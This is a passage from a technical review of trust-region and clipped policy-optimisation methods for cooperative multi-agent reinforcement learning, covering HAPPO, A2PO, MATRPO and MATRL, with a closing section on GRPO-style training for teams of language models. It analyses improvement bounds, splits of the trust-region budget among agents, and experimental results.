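PPO's clip would have prevented this extreme variance if it had kept the ratios inside its interval. With ε = 0.2, the squared product of 16 such ratios can't exceed $1.2^{32}$, or about 340, so the variance must come from ratios far outside the interval.

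*CAPO* (Deshmukh, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) also states that the variance grows exponentially with the number of agents already updated. It distinguishes the update order from the execution order, which determines whose actions each agent sees. HAPPO's agents act simultaneously, so only the update order matters for them.

CAPO is for teams that act in a fixed order and avoids multiplying ratios. It models the reward as a sum of one part per agent, then samples the later agents' choices from their current policies. Every agent gets the same number of these simulated choices, whatever its place in the order. However, the estimates are biased when the reward depends on how actions combine, as in the two-agent game with rewards of 8, 6 and −12.

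### Capping the weight at 1

Le and Ta keep the preceding-agent ratio but stop it from exceeding 1. Agent m's surrogate becomes

$$L_m^{\text{cap}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r_m-1)\,\min(r_{1:m-1},\,1)\,A\big]$$

With the cap, the variance of the weighted advantage cannot exceed ξ², however many agents have already updated. Applying the cap to HAPPO and HATRPO gives clip-HAPPO and clip-HATRPO, which add no settings to tune.

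The cap introduces bias, because it ignores how much more likely some of the predecessors' actions have become. Let $d_i$ be the largest total change in agent i's action probabilities in any state, which is twice the total variation. The improvement bound is

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\Big[L_m^{\text{cap}} - \frac{4\gamma\xi}{1-\gamma}\,d_m\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i - \xi\, d_m\sum_{j<m} d_j\Big]$$

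The last term comes from the cap. With γ = 0.99, its coefficient is ξ, while the coefficient of the ordinary penalty is 396ξ. The cap therefore barely weakens the bound, but mainly because the bound is already so conservative that it can guarantee an improvement only if the $d_i$ add up to less than about 0.0025.

Le and Ta also give a convergence rate. After K rounds, a policy drawn at random from those rounds is an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon_K$ by changing its policy alone:

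$$\varepsilon_K = O\left(\frac{\xi\sqrt{N\log n}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt{K}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of actions per agent. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves the possible gain. With the constant from the proof, it takes about 920,000 rounds to bring the possible gain below 1 for five agents with ten actions each, ξ = 1 and γ = 0.99.

The proof, however, only bounds how much an agent could have gained on average by using one fixed alternative policy in every round. A Nash equilibrium also requires that the agent have no better response to the policies its teammates used in the round drawn. The average gain can be small even when better responses exist in many rounds, so the theorem needs a further argument.

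### A weight that can only shrink

The uncapped weight averages exactly 1 under the old policies. The cap lowers this average by the total variation distance between the predecessors' old and new joint policies, so the average tends to fall as more agents update.

Suppose each predecessor's ratio is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. The average capped weight is then 0.90 for the second agent, 0.77 for the ninth and 0.69 for the 17th. For the 17th agent, about 40 per cent of samples have a weight of 1 and another 40 per cent have a weight below 0.5.

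In the theoretical algorithm, this directly reduces later agents' updates. With β for the strength of the KL penalty, the new policy is proportional to

$$\pi_m(a_m \mid s)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min(r_{1:m-1},1)\,Q\big]\Big)$$

If the weights are unrelated to the values, an average weight of 0.69 reduces the change in the scores inside the exponential by 31 per cent.

The effect on clip-HATRPO is weaker because HATRPO rescales each step to the KL limit δ, so reducing all the weights by the same factor doesn't shorten the step.

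The effect on clip-HAPPO depends on the optimiser. Kuba and colleagues trained HAPPO with Adam, which divides each gradient by its typical size in recent steps. If an agent always updated last, Adam would largely cancel the effect of its smaller weights. With a random order, the typical size reflects updates from many different places in the order, so the agent takes smaller steps in rounds when it updates late.

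The cap can also reverse an update. In the two-agent game, suppose noisy data leads agent 1 to raise its probability of A from 0.4 to 0.48. A is then better than B for agent 2 by 0.24, and agent 2 would estimate this correctly using the full weights of 1.2 for A and 0.87 for B. The cap lowers the first weight to 1, which makes B appear better by 1.36. Agent 2 then moves away from the best joint action because the capped weight leaves out agent 1's increase in the probability of A.

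### Results with the cap

Le and Ta compared the capped algorithms with HAPPO, HATRPO and MAPPO. They gave every agent its own network and ran at least three training seeds. Clip-HAPPO performed best overall on nine Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, and its gains were clearest on the walker and a many-agent swimmer. Clip-HATRPO beat HATRPO on all nine tasks.

Clip-HAPPO came first on two of three very hard StarCraft maps. MAPPO did slightly better on the third, 27m_vs_30m, which has the largest team and where HAPPO was unstable. MAPPO doesn't use the preceding-agent ratio, so it doesn't need a cap to avoid the variance that ratio adds. It did worse than clip-HAPPO on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, which mixes two kinds of unit. In three simple particle tasks with at most three agents, the differences were negligible.

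The cap helped on most tasks when there was less data. When Le and Ta halved the number of parallel simulations from 20 to 10, clip-HAPPO outperformed HAPPO on five of six robot tasks. With five simulations, it did better on four of the six.

High variance doesn't predict where the cap helps, though. HAPPO and clip-HAPPO performed similarly on the 17-agent humanoid, which had by far the highest variance. Clip-HAPPO did better on the six-agent walker, where the variance peaked at only about 10. Le and Ta acknowledge that noisy updates may sometimes help agents explore.

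Sharing a network spreads the effect of a noisy update to the whole team. When the agents shared a network, HAPPO's results on three StarCraft maps varied more between runs than those of MAPPO, CoPPO or clip-HAPPO, and some HAPPO runs on MMM2 did not converge.

### An error that later agents cannot control

Capping the weight does not bring the advantages up to date. In *Order Matters*, Wang and colleagues address this with agent-by-agent policy optimisation (A2PO), which re-estimates the advantages before each agent's update.

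They begin with a simple sequential scheme, in which agent i starts from the partly updated team but still uses advantages from the old one. Let $\alpha_j$ be agent j's largest total variation in any state. The possible error in agent i's surrogate then includes

$$\frac{2\xi}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j<i}\alpha_j$$

Agent i can't reduce this term, because it depends only on the predecessors' updates. With γ = 0.99 and four predecessors that have each moved 1 per cent of their probability, the term is 8ξ. An agent's update might therefore undo some of its predecessors' improvement. Wang and colleagues find a similar term for HAPPO that is twice as large, and conclude that HAPPO guarantees improvement for the whole round but not for each agent's update.

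The term in the bound overstates HAPPO's error. If agent i keeps its old policy, HAPPO correctly estimates its contribution to the return as zero, yet the term remains. An agent can thus limit the damage by changing its policy less, but it can't be sure of the right direction. If its predecessors have changed enough, the old advantages may favour the wrong action, and then even a small step lowers the return.

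### Correcting the advantages

A2PO's preceding-agent off-policy correction reduces the influence of future steps at which the predecessors would now act differently. With $e_t$ for the error in the critic's estimate at step t, the corrected advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = e_t + \sum_{l\ge1}\gamma^l\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{l}\lambda\,\min\big(1,\,r_{1:i-1,\,t+k}\big)\Big)e_{t+l}$$

Without the minimum, this would be the generalised advantage estimate that MAPPO uses. If the predecessors are now half as likely to take their recorded actions at the next step, the errors from that step onwards count half as much. This estimate caps the ratio at 1 only for future steps, while Le and Ta cap it at 1 for the current step.

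With this correction, the error in agent i's surrogate is at most

$$\frac{4\gamma\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha_i\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_j + \frac{\kappa_i}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\kappa_i$ is the largest error left in the corrected advantages. Agent i can make the first part as small as it likes by limiting its own change. If $\kappa_i$ is small enough, each agent's update has its own improvement guarantee, and these add up to a guarantee for the team.

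A smaller step doesn't reduce $\kappa_i$. Wang and colleagues argue that $\kappa_i$ shrinks as the critic learns, but they couldn't measure it. Instead, they compared A2PO with a method that collects new data after every agent's update, which keeps its advantages up to date. A2PO matched or exceeded that method's final performance while letting all the agents use the same batch.

An ablation gives more direct support. Adding the correction to HAPPO improved it significantly, but a similar correction did not generally improve MAPPO or CoPPO. A2PO still outperformed the corrected HAPPO, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to A2PO's clipping of the preceding-agent ratio.

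### What the tighter bound means

Wang and colleagues compare how far each method's surrogate can be from the true return. To shorten the formulas, write

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-x)}$$

which is zero at x = 0 and grows with x. The limits are:

| Method | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| MAPPO | $\frac{4\xi}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \alpha_i$ |
| CoPPO and HAPPO | $4\xi\sum_i \alpha_i\, f(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_N)$ |
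| A2PO | $4\xi\sum_i \alpha_i\, f(\alpha_1+\dots+\alpha_i) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_i\kappa_i$ |

For A2PO, each agent's term includes only its own change and those of its predecessors, while every term for CoPPO and HAPPO includes the whole team's change. A method can guarantee an improvement only when its surrogate rises by more than the possible error, so the next table compares these errors with the largest possible rise. The table assumes five agents, γ = 0.99, ξ = 1 and a perfect correction.

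| | Each agent changes by 0.001 | Each agent changes by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO's error | 2.0 | 20 |
| CoPPO's and HAPPO's error | 0.66 | 16.6 |
| A2PO's error | 0.44 | 14.2 |
| Largest rise in the surrogate | 1.0 | 10 |

When each agent moves 0.1 percentage points of probability, CoPPO, HAPPO and A2PO can guarantee an improvement, and A2PO needs the smallest rise to guarantee it. When each agent moves a full percentage point, none of the methods can guarantee one. Practical updates are often larger than that, since a clip at ε = 0.2 nominally allows a total variation of up to 0.1, or ten percentage points.

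A2PO's lead in the first column also depends on a very accurate correction. The lead disappears if the $\kappa_i$ average more than about 0.0004, because the bound multiplies them by 100. The paper's condition for the tightest bound can't hold for every agent, since it requires the last agent's error to be negative. The total error can still be small enough when that condition fails.

A tighter bound doesn't necessarily mean better results. MAPPO has the loosest bound, but it averaged a win rate of 88.7 per cent on nine StarCraft maps, compared with 81.9 per cent for HAPPO. HAPPO's agents shared a network in this test, which isn't allowed under its theory. A2PO averaged 96.9 per cent, with a median win rate of 100 per cent on 27m_vs_30m. In five-a-side football, A2PO averaged 9.0 goals, compared with 2.7 for HAPPO.

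### Choosing the order and the clip range

A2PO also changes the order in which agents update. Its semi-greedy rule alternates between picking an agent at random and picking the remaining agent with the largest average absolute advantage, on the idea that this agent has more to gain from its update. Large advantage estimates can also come from a poor critic, however, and Wang and colleagues warn that always choosing the largest may make the team converge too early.

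To limit each update, A2PO uses double clipping like CoPPO's, but the inner clip covers only the agents that have already updated and is half as wide as the outer one. The outer range grows with the agent's place m:

$$\varepsilon_m = \varepsilon\Big(c + (1-c)\,\frac{m}{N}\Big)$$

Wang and colleagues set c to 0.5 in all tasks. Early agents get a tighter range because their changes affect every agent that updates later. For ε = 0.2, the table shows how far each of five agents can raise its ratio on a sample with a positive advantage, however much its predecessors have raised theirs.

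| Place | Adaptive range | Guaranteed ratio, same range for all | Guaranteed ratio, adaptive range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 1.09 |

The adaptive clipping range makes the agents' room to update more equal, mainly by giving the first agent less. The last agent's guaranteed room stays the same, but it benefits indirectly because the agents before it change their policies less, which keeps the product of their probability ratios closer to 1.

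In the ablations, the semi-greedy rule outperformed a fixed cycle, a random order and a purely greedy order on all the main test tasks. The adaptive range also improved A2PO's results. Both effects were weaker when the agents were alike or had symmetrical roles. On the StarCraft map MMM2, one agent often had the smallest advantages under fixed and random orders, but under the greedy order its advantages were comparable to its teammates'.

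These experiments provide less evidence about very long update orders, because Wang and colleagues saved time by dividing large teams into blocks and updating each block together. They used three blocks for the 27 agents on 27m_vs_30m and five for the 17-agent humanoid, so no agent had more than four earlier updates to account for. Even so, A2PO took between 5 and 60 per cent longer to train than MAPPO on the six tasks they timed.

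### Does the order matter in practice?

HAPPO and HATRPO draw a new random update order in every round, so in the long run each agent gets every place equally often and none is permanently at a disadvantage. In a team of 17, each agent goes last in about 6% of rounds.

A random update order spreads the noise among the agents but doesn't reduce it, because some agent still has to go last in each round. If the variance grows by a factor of 2.4 per place and reaches 1,000,000 for the 17th agent, the average over all places is still about 100,000. A single bad update can also harm every agent, since the whole team collects the next batch with the resulting policy.

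Kuba and colleagues' convergence proof also depends on a random order, but Le and Ta's argument for their convergence rate works with either a fixed or a random order.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether a fixed update order hurts performance. Kuba and colleagues trained HATRPO on two Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, with two and six agents. It finished with worse performance under a fixed order than under a random one, especially with six agents, though it still beat MAPPO. Le and Ta tested HAPPO and clip-HAPPO on the six-agent walker and the 17-agent humanoid and found little difference between fixed and random orders.

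Both findings may be correct, because the two studies used different algorithms and tasks. Variance alone doesn't explain the disagreement. If it did, a fixed order should have done the most harm on the 17-agent humanoid, which had the noisiest late updates. Le and Ta also consider HATRPO less vulnerable to high variance than HAPPO, yet HATRPO was the one that did worse with a fixed order. Running both algorithms on the same tasks, with the same orders and enough seeds, would show whether the algorithm or the task makes the difference.

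## Dividing one trust region among the agents

A2PO's adaptive clip range lets agents change their policies by different amounts, depending on their place in the update order. An algorithm can also set each agent's limit according to how much that agent could gain from the batch. HATRPO instead gives every agent the same KL limit, even when one has far more to learn than the others.

### A joint limit is a budget

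As in HATRPO's bound, the KL divergences of agents that act independently add up to that of the joint policy:

$$D_{KL}(\pi,\tilde\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_i \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)}{\tilde\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)}\Big] = \sum_i D_{KL}(\pi_i,\tilde\pi_i)$$

The joint KL divergence is the sum of the agents' KL divergences, because each logarithm depends on one agent's action and averaging over the teammates' actions leaves it unchanged. The agents can therefore divide a joint limit δ into shares $\delta_i$. The δ/N rule of Sun and colleagues applies to total variation, for which the agents' sum is only an upper bound on the joint value.

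The penalty in HATRPO's improvement bound is a constant times the sum of the agents' divergences, so it depends only on the total. For a given total, the guarantee is therefore strongest under the division that raises the surrogate most, which need not be an even split.

### The best split for small steps

Let $x_i$ be the change in the weights of agent i's network. For small changes, the surrogate rises by $g_i^{\mathsf T}x_i$, where $g_i$ is its gradient, and the agent's divergence is $\frac{1}{2}x_i^{\mathsf T}H_ix_i$. The matrix $H_i$ is the same matrix of second derivatives that HATRPO uses, also known as the Fisher information matrix. An agent that spends its whole share $\delta_i$ in the best direction gains

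$$\sqrt{2\delta_i}\;G_i, \qquad G_i = \sqrt{g_i^{\mathsf T}H_i^{-1}g_i}$$

$G_i$ is the length of the gradient in the Fisher metric, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the weights.

The gain grows with the square root of the share, so doubling an agent's share raises its gain by only 41 per cent. Moving budget from one agent to another helps until an extra unit would earn the same from both, which happens when $G_i/\sqrt{2\delta_i}$ is equal for all agents. The shares are then proportional to the squared norms:

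$$\delta_i = \delta\,\frac{G_i^2}{\sum_j G_j^2}, \qquad \text{total gain} = \sqrt{2\delta\textstyle\sum_j G_j^2}$$

Suppose two agents have norms of 3 and 1, and δ = 0.02.

| Split | Agent 1's share | Agent 2's share | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.566 |
| Best | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.632 |
| All to agent 1 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.600 |

The best split gains 12 per cent more than an equal split, and giving agent 2 no share at all also beats an equal split. With N agents, the best split can gain up to √N times as much as an equal one, reaching that maximum when only one agent has a nonzero gradient.

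TRPO would produce this split automatically if it treated the team as one agent. With separate networks and independent actions, the team's Fisher matrix has no terms that link different agents. A single joint step therefore multiplies every $H_i^{-1}g_i$ by the same number, so each agent's divergence is proportional to $G_i^2$. HATRPO does not produce this split because it rescales each agent's step to the full limit.

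Some bounds depend on how the trust region is split. For *TeamTR*, a trust-region method for teams of language models, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive a penalty that grows with $\sum_i\sqrt{\delta_i}$. For a given total, this sum is largest when the split is even. In the example it is 0.200 for the even split, 0.179 for the best split and 0.141 if agent 1 gets everything. But the gain also grows with the square root of each share, so a smaller penalty alone doesn't make a concentrated split better. Xie and colleagues used a limit of 0.01 for every agent.

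### When a small share is a problem

In another case of the two robots that must push a box together, robot 1 pushes with probability 0.5 and robot 2 with probability 0.9. Their gradient norms are 0.45 and 0.15, again a ratio of 3 to 1. Giving robot 1 nine tenths of the budget makes sense here, because robot 2 has little left to learn.

But an agent that has hardly begun to learn can also have a small gradient. Suppose two agents contribute separately to the team's reward, and each has a good action worth the same amount. Agent 1 picks its good action half the time and agent 2 only 1 per cent of the time. The squared norm is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of the good action, so agent 2 gets 3.8 per cent of the budget. With δ = 0.02, agent 2 can then raise its probability from 1 to about 1.4 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent under an even split. The norm would be just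 as small if agent 2 already picked the good action 99 per cent of the time. If the algorithm recomputes the shares every round, agent 2's share grows as agent 1 finishes learning, so the delay is temporary.

Noise causes a more lasting problem, because it makes an estimated gradient longer on average. Suppose that sampling noise raises agent 2's squared norm from 1 to 10 in the earlier example, while agent 1's estimate is exact. Agent 2 then receives 0.0105, more than half of the trust region, and its step is mostly in a random direction. The team gains roughly 0.46, slightly less than the 0.47 it would gain from an even split with the same noise. An allocation that accounted for the noise would raise the team's gain in that round to 0.60, but it would give agent 2 only about 0.0002, so agent 2 would barely learn.

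A noisy agent gets some of its teammates' budget if the algorithm ignores the noise, and too little budget if the algorithm corrects for it. A larger batch helps in both cases. *Quality-Aware Exploration Budget Allocation for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar choice when dividing the bonus rewards that encourage exploration, giving more to agents with better signals.

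The formula also doesn't account for how the agents' changes interact. In the earlier game where the reward is the product of two numbers, both gradients have the same length, so the formula gives an even split, which lowered the average reward to −0.56 when both agents updated at once. If agent 1 uses the whole budget and agent 2 stays fixed, agent 1's mean rises from −0.25 to 1.16 and the average reward rises to 0.29. An even split with updates in turn gives 0.94, so in this game updating in turn matters more than how the budget is divided.

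### MATRPO: an even split between neighbours

Li and He (2020), in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization*, divide TRPO's optimization problem among agents whose private rewards together make up the team's return. Their method, MATRPO, has no central critic. Agents know which actions their teammates took, but not their teammates' observations, rewards or policies.

Each agent trains its own copy of the whole team's policy and uses only its own part of that copy to act. It improves the copy using its private advantage, but all copies must change the probability of each action by the same ratio. Under this constraint, the agents' objectives add up to TRPO's objective for the team.

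The agents move towards agreement using the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a standard way to split an optimisation problem into linked parts. The algorithm picks a random pair of neighbouring agents. Both take a policy step, exchange their log ratios and adjust a multiplier that penalises further disagreement. Li and He used 100 to 500 of these exchanges per round. Each policy step has the same form as TRPO's, but with δ/N in place of δ and with the multipliers added to the gradient.

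This limit is stricter than the joint budget requires. Each copy covers every agent's actions, so if the copies start out identical and stay in full agreement, each diverges as much as the joint policy. A limit of δ/N on each copy then keeps the joint policy's divergence within δ/N, although the budget allows δ. The difference matters less in practice because Li and He set δ/N directly, to 0.003 for one task and 0.001 for the other.

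MATRPO was tested with 3 and 6 agents that had to cover a set of landmarks, and with 8 and 12 agents that collected treasure. In the landmark task, only one agent earned a reward for coverage, and the rest received only penalties for collisions. MATRPO did about as well as a single controller trained with TRPO, except with three agents, where the single controller did better and came close to the best possible result. Agents trained independently did poorly. In the treasure task, the hunters learned to keep away from one another because only collisions affected their rewards. These results support sharing information between agents with private rewards, but they don't test the even split of the trust region, because no version used a different split.

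### Learning each agent's limit

Li and colleagues measure non-stationarity by the largest KL divergence between the old and new joint policies of an agent's teammates. In any one situation, the teammates' divergence equals the whole team's divergence minus the agent's own, so limiting the whole team's divergence also limits how much any agent's environment can change.

Li and colleagues argue against dividing the trust region evenly among the agents. If agents 1 and 2 affect each other and agent 3 affects neither, an even split may leave agents 1 and 2 too free to disturb each other while restricting agent 3 for no benefit. They call this the trust-region decomposition dilemma. The dilemma is better explained by the fact that the same amount of divergence does more harm when teammates depend on the agent. Li and colleagues suggest instead that it arises because the agents' separate divergences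 don't add up to the joint divergence, but by their own theorem, these do add up when the policies are independent.

The experiment used three versions of a task with three agents and three landmarks. The agents were independent in the first, two depended on each other in the second, and all three did in the third. It compared no limits, equal limits, and limits chosen by hand to fit the dependencies. The hand-chosen limits gave faster learning and better results. However, only the version with two dependent agents distinguishes them from both alternatives, because they are the same as no limits when the agents are independent and the same as equal limits when all three depend on each other. In that version, they also leave the independent agent unrestricted, so the total budget isn't held constant.

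The MAMT algorithm learns each agent's limit during training. To estimate how strongly agents depend on one another, it measures how much a critic's value changes when a teammate's action is left out. Each agent also predicts its teammates' actions, and the gap between these predictions and the teammates' current policies indicates how much those policies have changed. A graph neural network, which passes information between linked agents, learns how the individual limits relate to this change. MAMT then adjusts the limits to balance higher returns against non-stationarity, with a penalty if the limits add up to more than δ. Each agent applies its limit as a KL penalty with weight $1/\delta_i$, a form of mirror descent. The agents have separate rewards, but what benefits one never harms another.

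On two simpler tasks, Spread and Multi-Walker, MAMT performed about as well as a version that gave every agent the same limit. It did clearly better on Rover-Tower and Pursuit, which have more agents and dependencies that change over time. But in 84 to 95 per cent of training steps, depending on the task, MAMT's limits added up to no more than δ. MAMT therefore set the total as well as how it was divided among the agents, and either could explain its better results.

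### A small game over the proposed updates

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Multi-Agent Trust Region Optimization* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes MATRL, a method that gives each agent its own trust region instead of dividing a joint budget. Each agent first computes an update as if its teammates would stay the same, which gives no guarantee when all agents change at once. If two agents each change by a small α, the joint change is close to 2α, so the penalty in the bound is about four times as large as for one agent.

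MATRL then sets up a game in which each agent either keeps its old policy or adopts the proposed one. It estimates the payoffs from the existing batch. In the product game, the proposals are means of 0.75 and −0.75, and the average rewards are:

| | Agent 2 keeps its policy | Agent 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 keeps its policy | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Agent 1 moves | 0.19 | −0.56 |

The algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium of this game. In this example, it is an equilibrium for either agent to move while the other stays. If the equilibrium is mixed, each agent blends its old and proposed policies, using the equilibrium probabilities as weights. Each agent then updates again in response to its teammates' blended policies. If agent 1 moves to 0.75 and agent 2 stays at 0.25, and each mean may again move by up to 1 from its old value, the final means are 0.75 and 1.25. The average reward is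 then 0.94, the same as when the agents update in turn.

MATRL allows each agent its own reward, even if the rewards conflict. With two agents, or with any team that shares a reward, the small game always has an equilibrium in which no agent mixes, which makes the game easier to solve. Wen and colleagues state that such an equilibrium always exists, but it may not exist when three or more agents have separate rewards. For instance, if agent 3 always prefers its new policy, agents 1 and 2 can be left in a game where one wants their choices to match and the other wants them to differ.

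The game also grows quickly, with $2^N$ payoffs per agent, or 32 for five agents and about 134 million for 27. In games with two to four agents, training MATRL took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long as training independent PPO. MATRL earned a total reward of 18 in a two-agent fruit-collecting game where independent PPO stayed at −2. On a simulated hopper with three agents, it also beat several methods that use centralised training. Removing either the small game or the final response lowered the scores.

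### Uneven limits in HATRPO

*Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2025) applies the budget idea to HATRPO, where all agents share one reward. It replaces HATRPO's equal limits on each agent's divergence with a single limit on the sum of the divergences, and proposes two ways to divide that limit among the agents.

HATRPO-W uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints. It borrows a method called water-filling, which engineers use to divide transmission power among noisy channels. Each agent gets

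$$\delta_i = \max\Big(0,\ \frac{U_i}{\lambda}-1\Big)$$

where $U_i$ is an estimate of what the agent can gain, and the algorithm adjusts λ until the shares add up to the budget. The agents then update in order of $U_i$, highest first.

This rule differs from the squared-norm split. It would be the best rule if an agent's gain were $U_i\log(1+\delta_i)$. That gain is almost proportional to $\delta_i$ when the budget is small, so nearly all of the budget goes to the agent with the highest score. With scores of 3 and 1 and a budget of 0.02, agent 1 gets all of it. Agent 2 would receive a share only if its score were within 2 per cent of agent 1's. The budgets in the robot experiments were even smaller. Shek and colleagues report that HATRPO-W's updates alternated between agents in one task, which fits this pattern.

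The definition of $U_i$ is also a problem. The paper defines it as the agent's average advantage under its old policy, which is zero when the advantages are exact. Unless the code computes something else, the shares depend on estimation errors.

HATRPO-G divides the budget greedily. It computes a trial update for each remaining agent using the whole remaining budget, then divides the agent's gain by the divergence of its update. It updates the agent with the highest ratio, subtracts that agent's divergence from the budget, and repeats. For small steps, the first agent chosen would use the entire budget, so its teammates get only what its line search leaves unused.

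Shek and colleagues tested HATRPO-G and HATRPO-W on three kinds of task with the same total budget as HATRPO. In a matrix game where four agents earn the top reward of 1.5 only if they all choose action 1, both methods needed fewer steps than HATRPO to reach 99 per cent of that reward, especially with small budgets. In a two-agent game with continuous actions, HATRPO stayed near a low peak in the reward, while both methods gave agent 1 larger updates and reached the higher peak. They also earned notably higher returns on Multi-Agent MuJoCo's ant and half-cheetah tasks, with five training runs each. Compared with HATRPO, HATRPO-G improved final performance by 25.2 per cent overall and HATRPO-W by 22.5 per cent, but HATRPO-G's results had a standard deviation 39 per cent higher than HATRPO-W's.

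Both methods also replace HATRPO's random update order with a ranking, and A2PO's experiments showed that the order alone can improve results. Comparing each method with a version that ranks the agents but gives them equal limits would show how much of the gain comes from the uneven budget. A joint TRPO step would also be a useful comparison because it produces the squared-norm split without a separate allocation rule.

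## Clipped updates for teams of language models

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives the probability of each next token. Developers build teams of such models, for instance one that writes code and another that tests it, and train the whole team on whether the final result is right. Many methods for training such teams keep PPO's clipped objective but drop the critic. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that centralised critics don't scale well to the enormous range of possible prompts and replies.

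### Scoring replies against a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the critic with a comparison. The model samples G replies to the same prompt, and reply g earns a reward $R_g$. Its advantage is

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight replies are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Every token in a reply gets the same advantage, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) describes, and a KL penalty usually keeps the model close to a fixed reference model.

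If all the replies earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on the policy, as *NGRPO* (2025) points out. With four replies per group, an agent that succeeds half the time gets mixed results in 87.5 per cent of groups. That share falls to 19 per cent both for an agent that succeeds 95 per cent of the time and for one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, although the weaker agent has far more left to learn.

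The simplest team version samples G runs of the whole team and gives every agent the same advantage. This does not remove the centralised-decentralised mismatch. In the two-agent game with rewards of 8, 6 and −12, where each agent plays A with probability 0.4, agent 1's average advantage for A was −1.68. With groups of eight and no division by σ, it is −1.47, which is closer to zero because each sample also counts towards the mean. Both agents still move away from the best joint action.

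### A token or a whole reply as the action

If each token is an action, each has its own ratio, which is clipped separately. The ratio for a whole reply treated as one action is the product of its token ratios, just as a team's joint ratio is the product of its agents' ratios. When each of 1,000 tokens becomes 0.1 per cent more likely, the reply's ratio is about 2.7, far outside the usual clip interval.

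Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) therefore clips the geometric mean of the token ratios, which *HISPO* (2026) writes as

$$s = \Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

for a reply of T tokens. In the example, s is 1.001. The two choices can treat the same token differently. Suppose a reply with a positive advantage has four tokens with ratios of 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, and ε = 0.2. Token-level clipping removes the first token's gradient. Their geometric mean is 1.02, so under GSPO all four tokens keep their gradients.

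The geometric mean needs a much smaller ε, because at s = 1.2 a reply of 100 tokens would be about 83 million times as likely as before. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that GSPO often needs conservative thresholds, which may slow learning.

GSPO's ratio also has a side effect like that of CoPPO's joint ratio, but it affects tokens rather than agents. Once a reply's ratio reaches the clipping limit, all the reply's tokens lose their gradients, including those whose probabilities have hardly changed. The same thing would happen between agents only if the clipped ratio combined several agents' replies, which it doesn't in any of the four training methods examined below.

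### Agents that read each other's messages

The teams in earlier sections mostly acted at the same time on separate observations. If agent 2 instead reads agent 1's message before replying, its policy is $\pi_2(a_2 \mid x, a_1)$, where x is the task. The ratio for the whole conversation is still the product of the ratios for each reply, but the replies are no longer independent, so Zhao and Li's variance formula doesn't apply directly.

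An update to agent 1 also changes the prompts that agent 2 receives. Even within one group, conversations diverge after the first message, so later replies answer different prompts. *MAS-OPD* (2026) points out that plain GRPO still compares the rewards of these replies.

Agents may also act different numbers of times. A search agent might run three times in one conversation and not at all in the next. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), actions last for different lengths of time, so one agent chooses a new action while its teammates are still carrying out earlier ones.

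The agents may share one model, with different instructions for each role, or use separate models. *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (2026) measured each role's share of the gradient in a voting workflow with several solvers and an aggregator. The gradient was concentrated on the aggregator to a similar degree whether or not the roles shared trainable weights. The paper attributes this to the role itself and to averaging the loss over each reply. Averaging makes a 50-token verdict count as much as a 1,000-token solution, so each token in the verdict counts 20 times as much as one in the solution. When the roles share weights, the aggregator's gradient also changes the model that the solvers use.

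### Two writers with one reward

Multi-agent GRPO (MAGRPO), from Liu and colleagues, follows the Dec-POMDP model most closely. An action is a whole reply, and the agents reply at the same time without seeing each other's text. Each agent's advantage is the team's return minus the group mean, without division by σ.

MAGRPO uses no importance ratio or clip because it trains on fresh data. In multi-turn conversations, however, its pseudocode updates the agents once per turn, so the data are slightly out of date after the first update. With only one update per batch, a clip would have no effect, but *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) found that training can collapse in that setting without some other trust region.

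In one experiment, two 1.7-billion-parameter models summarised Reddit posts, one briefly and one in detail. They reached 94.5 per cent of the maximum return, compared with 36.7 per cent for a single 4-billion-parameter model, and produced text three times as fast. However, the single model was not trained on the task, and the reward measured simple features such as length and the number of transition words.

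The coding test is harder. One 3-billion-parameter model wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. The table gives the percentage of tests passed on HumanEval, a standard set of problems, and on CoopHumanEval, a set that Liu and colleagues chose because the problems can be divided.

| System | HumanEval | CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained pair | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Fine-tuned single model, 7 billion parameters | 65.6 | 66.7 |
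| MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| MAGRPO, several turns with error reports | 68.4 | 75.0 |

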